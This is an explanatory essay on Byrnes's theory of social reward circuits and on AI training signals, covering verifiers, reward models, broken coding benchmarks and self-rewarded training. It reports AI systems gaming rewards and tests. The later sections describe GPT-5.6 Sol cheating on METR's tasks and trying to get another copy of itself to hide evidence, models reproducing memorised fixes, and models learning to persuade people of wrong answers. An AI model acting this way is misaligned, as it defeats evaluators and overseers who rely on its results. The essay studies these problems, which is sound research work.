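Suppose Byrnes's friend Ahmed comes in looking miserable. If arousal is 0.5, the setting is +1 and Ahmed's apparent pleasure is −0.8, the valence changes by −0.4, so Byrnes finds the thought of Ahmed's misery unpleasant. The thought of cheering him up has positive valence because it includes a happier Ahmed, so Byrnes offers to help. If Ahmed were an enemy, with a setting of −1, the same misery would add 0.4 to the valence and be enjoyable. Byrnes suggests that the setting moves towards "friend" when good things happen around a person, such as when that person provides food.

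The same circuit can explain why Rita's low opinion hurts. It has no input for opinions, but the reflex occurs most often when someone makes eye contact with Byrnes or speaks to him, when that person is usually thinking about him. The circuit therefore mostly rewards him when people are pleased while thinking about him, and he learns to want their admiration. When Rita looks at him and implies that he is stupid, his cortex associates her with displeasure, and the circuit makes that unpleasant without needing to represent politics or stupidity.

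Byrnes also uses this to explain why some people crave admiration but have little compassion. People who barely react to a distant voice but react strongly to eye contact would get most of these rewards while someone else was thinking about them. He predicts that people with generally low arousal tend to fit this pattern, but he hasn't checked.

Envy was his original example of a social instinct in 2022, but he now doubts that it is one. A child who sees Sally drinking juice may be frustrated because the sight reminds him of juice he can't have. An empty shelf in a shop could frustrate the child in the same way. The feeling becomes social only when the child starts to blame Sally for it.

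### Sympathy reward and approval reward

In November 2025, Byrnes divided the circuit's effects into four kinds of reward, depending on whether the other person is a friend and whether that person is thinking about the observer.

| | The other person is thinking about something else | The other person is thinking about the observer |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy reward: wanting friends to be happy | Approval reward: wanting friends to think well of one |
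| Enemy | Schadenfreude reward: wanting enemies to suffer | Provocation reward: wanting to pick fights with enemies |

*Social drives 1* describes how sympathy reward can also make people avoid those who suffer. Looking away from a miserable friend stops the unpleasant signal as effectively as helping does, and so does deciding that the friend is fine or deserves no sympathy. Byrnes finds it harder to explain why people ever keep looking. Part of his answer is that they enjoy imagining how compassionate they appear to others.

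That enjoyment is an example of approval reward, the subject of *Social drives 2*. Byrnes thinks approval reward makes people seek credit, avoid blame and follow the norms of those they admire, and that this is why 13-year-olds copy 17-year-olds and ignore 40-year-olds. He guesses that some people imagine themselves through others' eyes 10,000 times a day for the small reward it brings. A commenter objected that approval can't explain how punishing norm-breakers began, since nobody would expect approval for it until it was already common. Byrnes replied that people first got angry at anyone who made their lives worse, and that observers then learned to treat anger as a sign of what someone values, so showing anger could win approval.

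The posts also explain how a thought alone can keep producing reward. According to Byrnes, the steering subsystem can defer to a predictor and issue a real punishment when someone merely believes a spider is near. If it punished people only while they could see the spider, they could close their eyes and feel better, and they would soon learn not to worry about hidden spiders. The same mechanism can keep the belief that a distant friend is suffering unpleasant for years.

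### What happens if the concepts drift

A commenter on Byrnes's 2022 account of imprinting pointed out that a predictor that stops learning would gradually become less accurate, because the learner's concepts, which are the predictor's inputs, keep developing. Byrnes accepted that this could happen and doubted that the brain could fix it directly, because it would have no independent ground truth. A gosling's predictor could, for example, train itself to be certain whenever it was already 95 per cent sure that it saw the mother, which might keep it accurate or might lead it to respond to noise. Byrnes also thought that drift might be less of a problem for brains than for artificial networks.

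Unlike the gosling's predictor, predictors of bodily feelings get new labels whenever people pay attention to their own bodies. If the concept of stress changes, labels from a person's own stress can retrain the predictor. But those labels can't correct the link between someone else's face and the concept of stress.

Another commenter suggested that a person who saw no human faces for months might lose that link and effectively become a psychopath. Byrnes replied that his theory doesn't lead to a firm prediction about this, because the representations might change much more slowly. Adults can still understand memories from decades earlier, he noted, so their concepts must stay fairly stable after early childhood. This is a reasonable argument for general stability, but it doesn't show that the particular concepts the circuit uses are stable enough. Without an estimate of how fast they change,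 this part of the theory is also hard to test.

The same commenter asked why people don't simply learn to think that everyone is happy, since the thought would be rewarding. Byrnes answered, as he did about the misread report card, that prediction error, not reward, shapes such beliefs. People do deceive themselves, but only indirectly and with mixed success. He also thinks that wishing Sally were happy doesn't activate the same concepts as believing it. He declined to explain why, because he didn't want to publish details of the brain algorithms involved.

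The commenter preferred the theory that the brain reads feelings from faces, perhaps from expressions too brief to notice consciously. Byrnes objected that blind people seem to have normal social intuitions, and that people quickly become aware of other things that trigger innate reactions, such as foul smells. Some neurons in the monkey superior colliculus respond to threatening expressions, which suggests that the brain may detect some feelings directly, but this couldn't explain a reaction to news about someone who is out of sight.

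### Evidence for the circuit

Byrnes is much surer of some parts of the theory than others. He considers the innate detectors and the short-term predictors "rock-solid". He feels "pretty good" about his account of how attention separates one's own feelings from another person's, although he rewrote that part in May 2026 to remove errors and what he called muddled thinking. He describes the compassion/spite circuit as much more speculative, and oversimplified at best. He expects the friend-or-enemy setting to consist of two groups of neurons that inhibit each other, as the groups for hunger and fullness do, but as far as he knows nobody has found them.

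Some evidence suggests that brains use shared representations for oneself and others. Millidge cites research in which seeing someone else in pain activated brain regions that also respond to one's own pain. Rats that see another rat receive electric shocks become more sensitive to pain themselves. But a brain region contains many neurons, so activity in the same region doesn't show that the same neurons represent both kinds of pain.

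Mirror neurons, which fire both when an animal does something and when it watches another animal do it, would be more direct evidence. Millidge thinks any efficient model of the world would contain them, because the concept of an action doesn't depend on who performs it. Byrnes considers much of the research on them unreliable and recommends Hickok's critical book *The Myth of Mirror Neurons*. His own theory requires some overlap, but not a special class of neurons.

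Helpful behaviour also has several possible explanations. Byrnes cites a 2014 study by Bartal and colleagues in which rats freed trapped rats, but only those they felt friendly towards. His circuit would produce this behaviour, but he concedes that rats might just find another rat's happy squeaks rewarding. He found no clear evidence about whether rats will go out of their way to hurt a rat they dislike.

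Byrnes suggests looking for the social attention reflex by locating a detector for members of the animal's own species, such as a face detector, and tracing where its neurons send their signals. Researchers could then study each of those places. Silencing the right cells should remove an animal's reaction to a companion's distress without affecting its reaction to its own pain. To rule out a simple reflex to squeaks, researchers would need a test in which the animal has to infer the distress from something it has learned, such as a light that previously came before a shock to itself.

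Psychological experiments seem less promising to Byrnes. When a commenter proposed several, including one on stage fright, he acknowledged that he could easily explain either a positive or a negative correlation between stage fright and looking at the audience's eyes. The theory's fit with everyday experience is therefore weak evidence for it.

### Whether people learn to care

A commenter on *Against empathy-by-default* proposed that people learn to be kind because kindness gets good reactions in almost every setting, so they come to expect good results from it. On this view, children from abusive homes sometimes become antisocial because kindness never benefited them. This explanation requires only ordinary innate signals, such as food, comfort and pain.

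Byrnes replied that people readily drop habits that no longer suit their circumstances. As a child he learned that he mustn't drive, but he started driving as soon as he was old enough. Children also depend on their parents' goodwill, yet adolescents are notorious for ignoring their parents' feelings. The commenter answered that kindness, unlike a ban on driving, continues to benefit people in adulthood. That answer works well for kindness among people who will meet again, but less well for anonymous help to strangers, because the helper gets no reaction. It could still explain such help if the habit generalises and rarely gets corrected.

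*Why Does Empathy Have an Off-Switch?* offers another alternative, in which humans evolved circuits for modelling other apes and then used the same circuits to model themselves. Empathy would then be on by default towards anyone who seems similar. This reverses the order in Byrnes's theory, where the predictor first learns from one's own feelings. The alternative would also have to explain why later learning doesn't separate the model of oneself from the model of others.

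Some experimental evidence suggests that people can learn to care about a particular person. According to the University of Southern California's Dornsife College, psychologists there linked another person's joy to rewards for the participants. The participants came to care more about that person, and the effect lasted after the rewards stopped. This supports the commenter's view that personal benefit can create concern for others. But Byrnes's circuit could produce the same result if the rewards made the person seem more like a friend, because their happiness would then be rewarding in itself. Over a longer period, concern that depends only on expected benefits should fade once it is clear that no more are coming, whereas the circuit could sustain concern for as long as the person still seemed like a friend.

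## Outside signals for AI systems: tests, rules and human judgments

Engineers have more options than evolution, which could train brains only with signals that genes can specify. They can write a program that computes the signal, ask people to supply it, or train one model and use its output to train another. All three kinds of signal come from outside the learner, but they cover different tasks and go wrong in different ways.

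| Signal | What computes it | What it covers | How it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game score or simulator | The rules of a game, or a program that imitates the physical world | Any situation the program can represent | The score differs from what the designer wanted, or the simulation differs from reality |
| Answer matching | A program that compares the final answer with a stored one | Questions with one short answer | The stored answer is wrong, or faulty reasoning leads to the right answer |
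| Unit tests | A program that runs the learner's code on chosen inputs | The behaviour that the tests happen to check | The tests reject correct code or accept incomplete code |
| Proof checker | A program that checks each step against the rules of logic | Proofs in a formal language | The formal statement isn't quite what the mathematician meant |
| Human labels | People | Anything people can judge | People make mistakes, hurry or fall for a misleading answer |
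| Reward model | A model trained on human or AI judgments | Answers similar to its training examples | It gives high scores to unusual answers that don't deserve them |

Programs that check answers, code and proofs are called verifiers. Like the brain's innate detectors, they follow fixed rules, and the learner can't change their results by misjudging its own work.

A signal can be computed exactly as specified and still reward the wrong behavior. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) describes a program that Dario Amodei and Jack Clark trained on a boat-racing game in 2016. The program learned to circle in a small lagoon and hit the same targets repeatedly, which earned it a high score even though it lost every race.

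### Rule-based reward in DeepSeek-R1

Mathematics and programming suit verifiers because checking an answer is often much easier than finding one. The Chinese company DeepSeek used verifiers in these fields to teach a language model to reason. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes a first version, DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The company started with a model that had learned only to predict text and trained it with reinforcement learning, without any human examples of good reasoning.

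For a maths question, a program compared the model's final answer with a reference answer and gave a reward of 1 if they matched and 0 if they didn't. For a programming problem, test cases checked the model's answer. The model also got a reward for putting its reasoning and its final answer in the required places, but no rule scored the reasoning itself.

The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and the training algorithm compared each answer's reward *r* with the rewards of the whole group:

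*A* = (*r* − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training then made answers with a positive *A* more likely and answers with a negative *A* less likely. If 4 of the 16 answers are correct, and the reward for format is ignored, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an *A* of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 are correct or all are wrong, the rewards don't differ and the model learns nothing from the question. This kind of training therefore needs a model that already gets some answers right, which the earlier training on text provides.

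Training lasted 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions answered 16 times, so the rules graded about 5.3 million answers, far more than people could have graded. The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a competition for American high school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. Its answers became longer, and it checked its earlier steps more often, although no rule directly rewarded checking.

The model also developed habits that the rules did not cover, such as mixing English and Chinese in its reasoning. To train the final model, DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek added a reward equal to the proportion of words in the right language. In an experiment on a smaller model, this reward kept the language consistent but made the model slightly worse at programming. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of the training questions because it is hard to tell whether a proof is correct.

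*DeepSeek-R1* gives two reasons for not using learned reward models on these tasks. DeepSeek had observed that these models are vulnerable to reward hacking, in which the learner finds ways to score highly without doing what the designers wanted. Retraining a reward model also takes a lot of computing power and complicates the rest of the training.

However, an earlier DeepSeek model wrote the test cases for some of the programming problems, so those verifiers depended partly on a learned model. The researchers ran the tests on old submissions that they knew to be right or wrong, discarded tests that failed correct submissions, and kept those that exposed faulty ones. They therefore chose the tests using evidence from outside the model.

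### How a learned concept can supervise

No simple rule can determine whether advice is helpful or a poem is good. For such tasks, DeepSeek used reward models, whose scores depend on learned concepts. Fixed circuitry in the brain can't use learned concepts this way, because the genome doesn't encode where each concept will form. But an engineer can add an output to a network and train that output to represent the concept, so its location and meaning are known from the start.

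DeepSeek's reward model for helpfulness has the same architecture as DeepSeek-R1, plus an output that produces a single number. Its training data consisted of 66,000 pairs of answers, with a label for the better answer in each pair. In the standard method for such data, the model gives the answers scores *r*₁ and *r*₂, and the probability that people or other judges prefer the first is:

P(first is better) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*₁ − *r*₂))

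For example, if the first answer scores 2 points more than the second, the predicted probability is 88 per cent. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the labels. Engineers can then freeze the reward model and use its score as the reward for a different model.

DeepSeek got the preference labels from another of its models, DeepSeek-V3, which judged each pair of answers four times, with the answers in random order. The researchers averaged the four judgments and dropped any pair without a clear winner. They also kept the preferred and rejected answers similar in length overall, so that the reward model wouldn't just learn to favour long answers. DeepSeek-V3 had itself learned what counts as a good answer from human writing and further training. A reward model therefore turns a learned concept into a training signal, but only after earlier signals have trained that concept.

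A frozen reward model gets no new labels to correct its mistakes. A learner rewarded for high scores will search for outputs the model overrates, rather than encountering them only by chance.

### What happens under heavy optimisation

In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured the effect of optimising answers for a reward model's score. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller reward models on its labels. They then selected answers that a small model scored highly, or trained a system to produce such answers, and scored the results with the large model. As optimisation continued, the small model's scores kept rising, while the large model's scores rose at first and then fell.

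The simplest way to optimise is to generate *n* answers and keep the one with the highest score. A standard measure of how far this moves the chosen answers from the model's usual ones is ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. If *d* is the square root of that measure, Gao and colleagues found that the improvement according to the large model roughly follows:

improvement = *d*(α − β*d*)

Here α measures how useful the small reward model is to begin with, and β measures how quickly its errors reduce the improvement. Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25. Choosing the best of 6 answers gives an improvement of about 0.75, and choosing the best of 150 gives the maximum of 1. With 22,000 answers, the improvement falls back to 0.75, and with 24 million it disappears. Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models trained on more labels allowed more optimization before the improvement shrank.

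The decline occurs because a reward model's score combines an answer's real quality with an error, and a search for high scores selects for both. With few answers to choose from, differences in score may mostly reflect quality, but among millions, the top-scoring answer is more likely to have a very large error.

DeepSeek found the same pattern in 2025 without an artificial judge. *DeepSeek-R1* shows a training run in which the helpfulness reward kept rising while the model became worse at problems from Codeforces, a programming competition site. DeepSeek therefore limited its use of reward models, applying preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final training stage.

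The reward models seem to have helped when used this sparingly. During that last stage, the model's score on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general answers, rose from 62 to 88 per cent. But another language model judges the answers in AlpacaEval, so some of that gain may reflect preferences that language models share with each other but not with people. The model's Codeforces rating also rose, from 1746 to 2029, while rule-based rewards continued for reasoning tasks.

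### Tests that reject correct answers

Fixed rules can also be wrong. Some of the best evidence comes from benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for comparing models. SWE-bench gives a model a real problem report from one of 12 open-source Python projects, along with the project's code, and the model has to fix the problem. Hidden tests, taken from the project programmers' own fix, determine whether it has succeeded. DeepSeek took training problems from similar reports, so errors in such tests matter for training as well as for comparison.

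Software engineers working with OpenAI reviewed 1,699 of these problems in 2024, and OpenAI published 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review, in which at least six engineers examined each of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent. The rate for the whole benchmark is probably much lower, because OpenAI had picked problems that models often failed, but these flawed problems alone make up 16 per cent of the 500.

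In 35.5 per cent of the reviewed problems, the tests required details that a correct fix didn't need. For example, one set of tests required a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem report never mentioned, so a fix that worked without it would fail. In another 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for things that weren't in the report. One report described a single fault, but the original programmer had repaired three at once, and the tests covered all three.

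Errors like these don't average out during training. Suppose a model writes 16 fixes for the first problem, and 12 of them work, but only one of those uses the name `get_annotation`. The formula DeepSeek used gives that fix a score of 3.87 and the other 15 a score of −0.26, including the 11 that work. With enough problems of this kind, the model would learn to guess what the tests require.

A model can also pass because it has seen the solution before. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that were almost impossible to solve from their descriptions alone. In one case, the model's reasoning included details from the project's release notes about a parameter the tests required. Every leading model OpenAI checked could reproduce the original fix or specific wording for at least some problems. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended a newer one, SWE-bench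 Pro.

It withdrew that recommendation later in 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken. AI agents under human supervision counted 200 broken tasks in one review, and engineers counted 249 in another. Some tests accepted incomplete fixes. The engineers chose this as the main problem in 9.4 per cent of all tasks, and the agents did so in 4.1 per cent.

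By then, models' pass rate had risen from 23.3 per cent to 80.3 per cent in eight months. If 30 per cent of the tasks are broken, models must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of these passes may have been good fixes that happened to meet unreasonable tests, but others may have been incomplete fixes or solutions the models had memorised.

Other reviewers reached similar conclusions. A commenter quoted in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* checked the whole set and considered 15 to 24 per cent of the tasks unsolvable. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

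### Cheating and GPT-5.6 Sol

Copying can be hard to detect, and small changes in how evaluators treat it can greatly change a result. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the 50 per cent time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the evaluation used more than 100 programming tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

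METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits faults in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. In some runs, GPT-5.6 Sol obtained information about the hidden tests or the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup, though it thinks the wording of instructions can also affect the rate. It calculated the time horizon in three ways:

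| How METR treats cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure |

METR doesn't consider any of these estimates robust. Excluding attempts that involved cheating removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the second interval is so wide. The usual rule gives a narrower interval, but it counts undetected cheating as success. A developer who used the same tests as a training signal would have a worse problem, because each undetected instance would earn a reward and make cheating more likely.

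METR also reports that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post before publication. METR says it understood this as a check for confidential information and did not change its conclusions as a result. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on confidential information, so METR advises readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### Learning what the labeller would say

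People can judge things that no test covers, and they might notice that a model has cheated. But a predictor trained on human labels learns to predict those labels, even when they are wrong. In 2021, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described the problem this creates for advanced AI, which they called eliciting latent knowledge.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes an imagined AI that guards a diamond in a vault while a person watches through a camera. The AI can predict in detail what will happen in the vault, so its internal model may represent whether the diamond is still there. Engineers want to train an extra output to report this truthfully, and they use the answers of people who have watched the camera footage as labels.

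Training could produce an output that reports what the AI's internal model represents, or one that predicts what a person watching the footage would say. Suppose people mislabelled 20 of 1,000 training examples. The truthful output would fail to match those 20 labels, while the imitation of the labeller would match all 1,000, so training would favour the imitation. If people labelled every example correctly, both outputs would fit the labels equally well, and the result would depend on which one the network learns more easily. The two would then differ only when the footage was misleading, in which case the imitation would report that the diamond was safe even if the AI's internal model represented the theft.

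Engineers can reduce labelling mistakes by giving labellers more time, better tools or several camera angles. The remaining mistakes will be in situations that even well-equipped people can't judge, which is also where a truthful answer from the AI would be most valuable.

People training real AI systems have sometimes approved of results that were wrong. In a 2017 experiment at OpenAI and DeepMind, people trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball by choosing between short videos of its attempts. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the ball, which only made it look as if it had grasped the ball. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues reported in 2024 that after training on human feedback, language models became better at persuading people with limited time to accept wrong answers. Neither experiment shows whether the trained system internally represented the truth, so they support the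 concern about labels more directly than the concern about hidden knowledge.

### Corrupted reward channels

The robot hand's position determined what its judges could see, so it could influence its own training signal. Everitt and colleagues describe this kind of situation mathematically. They assume that a learner moves between states and that each state *s* has a true reward *R*(*s*) between 0 and 1. The learner never observes the true reward. It observes:

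*R*ₒ(*s*) = *C*ₛ(*R*(*s*))

The corruption function *C* can change the reward differently in each state. In the boat race, it raises the reward in the lagoon and leaves it unchanged elsewhere. In another example, a household robot learns that standing in the shower damages its reward sensor, which then always shows the maximum reward. *C* can also represent a learner that takes control of the reward channel.

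Everitt and colleagues judge a learner by its regret, which is how much less true reward it collects than an ideal agent that knows which environment it is in. They prove that if any true rewards and any corruption are possible, every learner's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible learner.

For example, suppose a robot has 100 minutes to divide between baking cakes and standing in the shower. In one possible world, baking is worth 1 point a minute and showering is worth nothing. In another, these values are reversed, but the sensor has different faults, so the robot sees the same rewards in both worlds. If it bakes for *k* minutes, it earns *k* points in the first world and 100 − *k* in the second. So it must fall at least 50 points short of the maximum of 100 in one of them, while the worst possible robot would fall 100 short. The proof pairs every possible world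 with a reversed one of this kind.

A corrupted sensor makes the same error in the same place every time, so its errors don't average out with more examples, unlike the random label errors that Angluin and Laird studied. A learner needs either some information that doesn't come through the faulty sensor or an assumption about where faults can occur.

Everitt and colleagues consider a milder case, in which the designers have made some states safe and only a limited number of others are corrupt. They show that even then, a learner that tries to allow for corruption by weighing up the possibilities can do almost as badly as possible. They recommend giving the learner evidence about a state from outside that state. For example, the robot could learn from stories about how people behave, or from a supervisor who evaluates the shower while the robot is somewhere else. The broken sensor would then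 not be its only source of information about the shower.

They also suggest making the learner less extreme through quantilisation, which picks at random from the options that look good instead of always taking the one that looks best. Suppose 200 states are truly good, and 5 corrupt ones look even better. A learner that maximises observed reward will choose a corrupt state, but a random choice among all 205 will do so only 2.4 per cent of the time. This works only if good states greatly outnumber corrupt ones, and the learner gives up some reward even when the signal is accurate.

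### The dispute over reward design

Byrnes thinks AI researchers put far too little work into choosing the signal. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), he estimates that a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning will have a few paragraphs on what the reward function should be, and the rest will cover how to maximise it. But a tiny change in the reward function can completely change what a system learns. AlphaZero, a program that learns board games, gets a reward of 1 for winning and −1 for losing. If the signs were reversed, it would learn to lose as skilfully as it now wins.

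He uses punishment to show why the choice is hard. A reward function can punish only behaviour that is detected. Punishing an AI for bad behaviour, which sounds sensible, is therefore the same in practice as punishing it for getting caught, which sounds like a mistake. The AI could avoid punishment by hiding what it does.

METR has a similar worry about using monitoring as a training signal. It praises OpenAI for not training GPT-5.6 Sol on its chain of thought, the text in which the model reasons before answering, because such training could teach a model to conceal its intentions in that text. METR finds it somewhat reassuring that the model's cheating was so easy to see, since OpenAI would probably also have noticed something worse. METR might become more concerned if future models misbehaved much less, because those models could have learned to avoid detection.

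Byrnes proposes looking for better reward functions in the brain. In a companion post, *Reward Function Design*, he says that human social instincts seem to prove that some reward functions produce agents that aren't ruthless. That is a good reason to study these instincts, but weaker evidence that engineers could copy the result. Nobody has yet identified the circuits in his theory, and human kindness may depend on things an AI would lack, such as a childhood among more powerful people.

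Another approach is to have the learner infer what its designers want. *Inverse Reward Design* treats the reward function as evidence of the designer's aims, which the learner should interpret in light of the situations the designer had in mind. If a robot encounters a kind of terrain its designer never considered, it shouldn't assume that the reward function applies there. When a commenter asked Byrnes about related methods, he welcomed them as part of the field but doubted that they would solve the problems that worry him most, partly because programmers would still have to find out which parts of a learned model represent a person or a person's values.

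People who are more optimistic about language models think that a model trained on a large part of what people have written has already learned concepts such as honesty and harm, so a few instructions or labels may be enough to select the right ones. In 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned large pretrained models on labels from much smaller models. The large models often became more accurate than the smaller ones, apparently because the labels only had to draw out knowledge the large models already had. The improvement was much smaller when the models had to predict which answers people would prefer, as a reward model does.

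Language models also tend to understand what people mean. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, Byrnes gives the example of asking Claude Code, an AI programming assistant, to make sure a file has no memory leaks. Deleting everything in the file would technically satisfy the request, but the assistant usually won't do that. He attributes this common sense to the way language models get most of their abilities, which is by imitating people. He argues that imitation also prevents them from going far beyond what people already know, and that AI which learns mainly from reward would lose both the common sense and this limitation.

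Developers now also train language models with reward, which makes this boundary less clear. DeepSeek-R1-Zero improved its reasoning through reward without human demonstrations, although it started from a model trained on human text. GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating shows that a language model can exploit a test despite what it has learned from people. It probably has the concept of cheating, since the incidents OpenAI shared with METR included attempts to get another copy of the model to hide evidence of misbehaviour.

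Pretraining may therefore provide the concepts that a fixed reward function can't describe, but something still has to make the model act on them. One commenter suggested to Byrnes that engineers could start with a trained model and build a steering subsystem that points to concepts inside it. Byrnes replied that he had proposed something similar in a plan for "mediocre" alignment. If the selected concept supplies the reward, it becomes a reward model, and a learner that optimises hard enough will search for cases that the reward model gets wrong.

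## AI models trained on their own judgments

A predictor whose only label is its own output has no error to learn from. But in 2025 several research groups trained language models without correct answers, human ratings or verifiers, and the models' scores on mathematics tests rose sharply. These results seem to contradict the argument that a learner needs an outside signal.

The error isn't zero in these experiments because a language model can give different answers to the same question. The model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and a program uses those probabilities to pick one at random, so one attempt at a problem may end in 12 and another in 15. Researchers can therefore compare an attempt with the model's other attempts, or rank attempts by how confident the model was. The model can learn from these differences, but its accuracy improves only if the answers it favours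 are right more often than the rest.

### Voting on the answer

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, used a vote as the label. TTRL stands for test-time reinforcement learning, because the model trains on the test questions themselves, though without seeing their answers. The method repeats four steps:

1. The model answers a question 64 times.
2. A program extracts the final answers and takes the most common one as the label.
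3. Answers that match the label get a reward of 1, and the others get 0.
4. The algorithm that DeepSeek used for DeepSeek-R1 makes the rewarded answers more likely, using 32 of the 64 attempts.

Suppose a model answers one question correctly 60 per cent of the time and another 40 per cent, and that each question has a single wrong rival. With 64 attempts, the right answer wins the vote on the first question about 95 per cent of the time, and the wrong answer wins just as often on the second. If each round of training multiplies the odds of the more common answer by 1.5, and we ignore the occasional upset, the model's accuracy changes like this:

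| Rounds of training | First question | Second question | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 40% | 50% |
| 1 | 69% | 31% | 50% |
| 2 | 77% | 23% | 50% |
| 5 | 92% | 8% | 50% |
| 10 | 99% | 1% | 50% |

A model trained on its own judgments becomes more consistent, but on average no more accurate. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that a voting reward pushes the probability of the model's most likely answer towards 1, whether or not that answer is right.

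Training raises average accuracy if more questions are like the first than the second. With 70 like the first and 30 like the second, accuracy starts at 54 per cent and approaches 70 per cent. The original model's vote was already right on those 70 questions, so the calculation predicts that training can't make the model more accurate than that vote.

Taking a majority vote over thousands of attempts would almost eliminate wrong labels on the first question, but would make a wrong label on the second practically certain. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes errors caused by too few samples from errors that would remain with unlimited samples. It concludes that the latter generally can't be identified without external supervision, so its method only reduces the effects of chance.

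### Results above the initial vote

The reported gains exceed this predicted ceiling. Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba. Its accuracy rose from 12.9 to 40.2 per cent on the 2024 AIME and from 46.7 to 83.4 per cent on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. After training, a single answer from this model was right more often than the original model's vote on every benchmark they compared. On another competition set, a smaller Qwen model beat its initial vote by more than 20 percentage points.

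The ceiling does not hold because the calculation treats each question separately, while a model uses the same weights for all of them. Training on the first question might strengthen a general habit, such as checking arithmetic, that raises accuracy on the second from 40 to 55 per cent. The vote on the second question would then produce the right label, and further training would reinforce it. Zuo and colleagues likewise argue that the labels improve as the model does.

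At least some of the improvement probably came from simpler habits, such as finishing an answer within the length limit. Before training, the smaller Qwen model got only 25.9 per cent of the easiest MATH-500 problems right, compared with 32.5 per cent of those at the second-hardest level. Its answers to the easiest problems were also the longest, averaging about 2,300 tokens (words or parts of words) when the limit was 3,072. Training raised its accuracy on these problems to 71.2 per cent and cut the average length to about 620 tokens. The model may already have known how to solve many of them but failed to finish or to state an answer. On the hardest problems, where fixing those failures would help less, accuracy rose only from 22.3 to 39.2 per cent.

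Zuo and colleagues also point out that many rewards are correct even when the label is wrong. On the AIME, the vote initially picked the right answer for only 37 per cent of questions, but 92 per cent of the rewards were correct, because most wrong answers differed from the wrong label and rightly got 0. However, rewards can be mostly correct and still reinforce a wrong answer. Suppose 5 per cent of attempts give the right answer, 15 per cent agree on one wrong answer, and the other 80 per cent are scattered among different wrong answers. Then 80 per cent of the rewards are correct, but every reward of 1 goes to a wrong answer.

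The method worked on other model families too, usually with smaller gains. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B improved from 48.6 to 63.7 per cent on MATH-500. But Mistral-Nemo fell from 0.8 per cent to zero on the AIME, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B got slightly worse on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. Zuo and colleagues trained for 10 passes through MATH-500 and 80 through the AIME, which has only 30 questions.

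### Confidence as a reward

Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, didn't compare the model's answers with one another. They rewarded the model for being confident, using a measure called self-certainty:

self-certainty = −average of ln(*Vp*)

*V* is the number of tokens in the model's vocabulary, and *p* is the probability the model gives to a token coming next. The average covers every token in the vocabulary at every position in the answer. If the vocabulary had only four tokens and the model gave them equal probabilities, the score would be 0. With probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, it would be 0.43, and with 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, it would be 2.08. The formula does not measure whether the answer is correct.

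Zhao and colleagues trained models on 7,500 problems from MATH, the collection that MATH-500 comes from. They compared the results with ordinary training, which rewards correct answers:

| Model | Accuracy before training | After rewards for confidence | After rewards for correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 54.4% | 61.2% | 63.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63.6% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 43.6% | 47.6% | 49.4% |
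| OLMo-2-7B-SFT | 30.2% | 37.2% | 37.4% |

The OLMo result is particularly useful because the model's developer published its training data, so other researchers can check whether the data included the test problems.

Rewarding Qwen2.5-3B for confidence in its maths answers also raised its score on a programming test from 9.3 to 15.3 per cent, whereas rewarding it for correct answers lowered the score to 8.5. The gain may partly reflect better instruction-following. In the printed examples, the model trained on confidence explained its approach and then wrote a program, while the other model sometimes just repeated the placeholder "YOUR CODE HERE".

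Other rewards that ignored correctness did badly in the same setup. Random rewards severely damaged Qwen2.5-3B. A different measure of confidence made Qwen2.5-1.5B repeat a single character whatever the question. Self-certainty itself couldn't raise the near-zero accuracy of a Llama model that had no training in following instructions, and it made Qwen2.5-7B worse after a brief improvement until the researchers reduced the learning rate.

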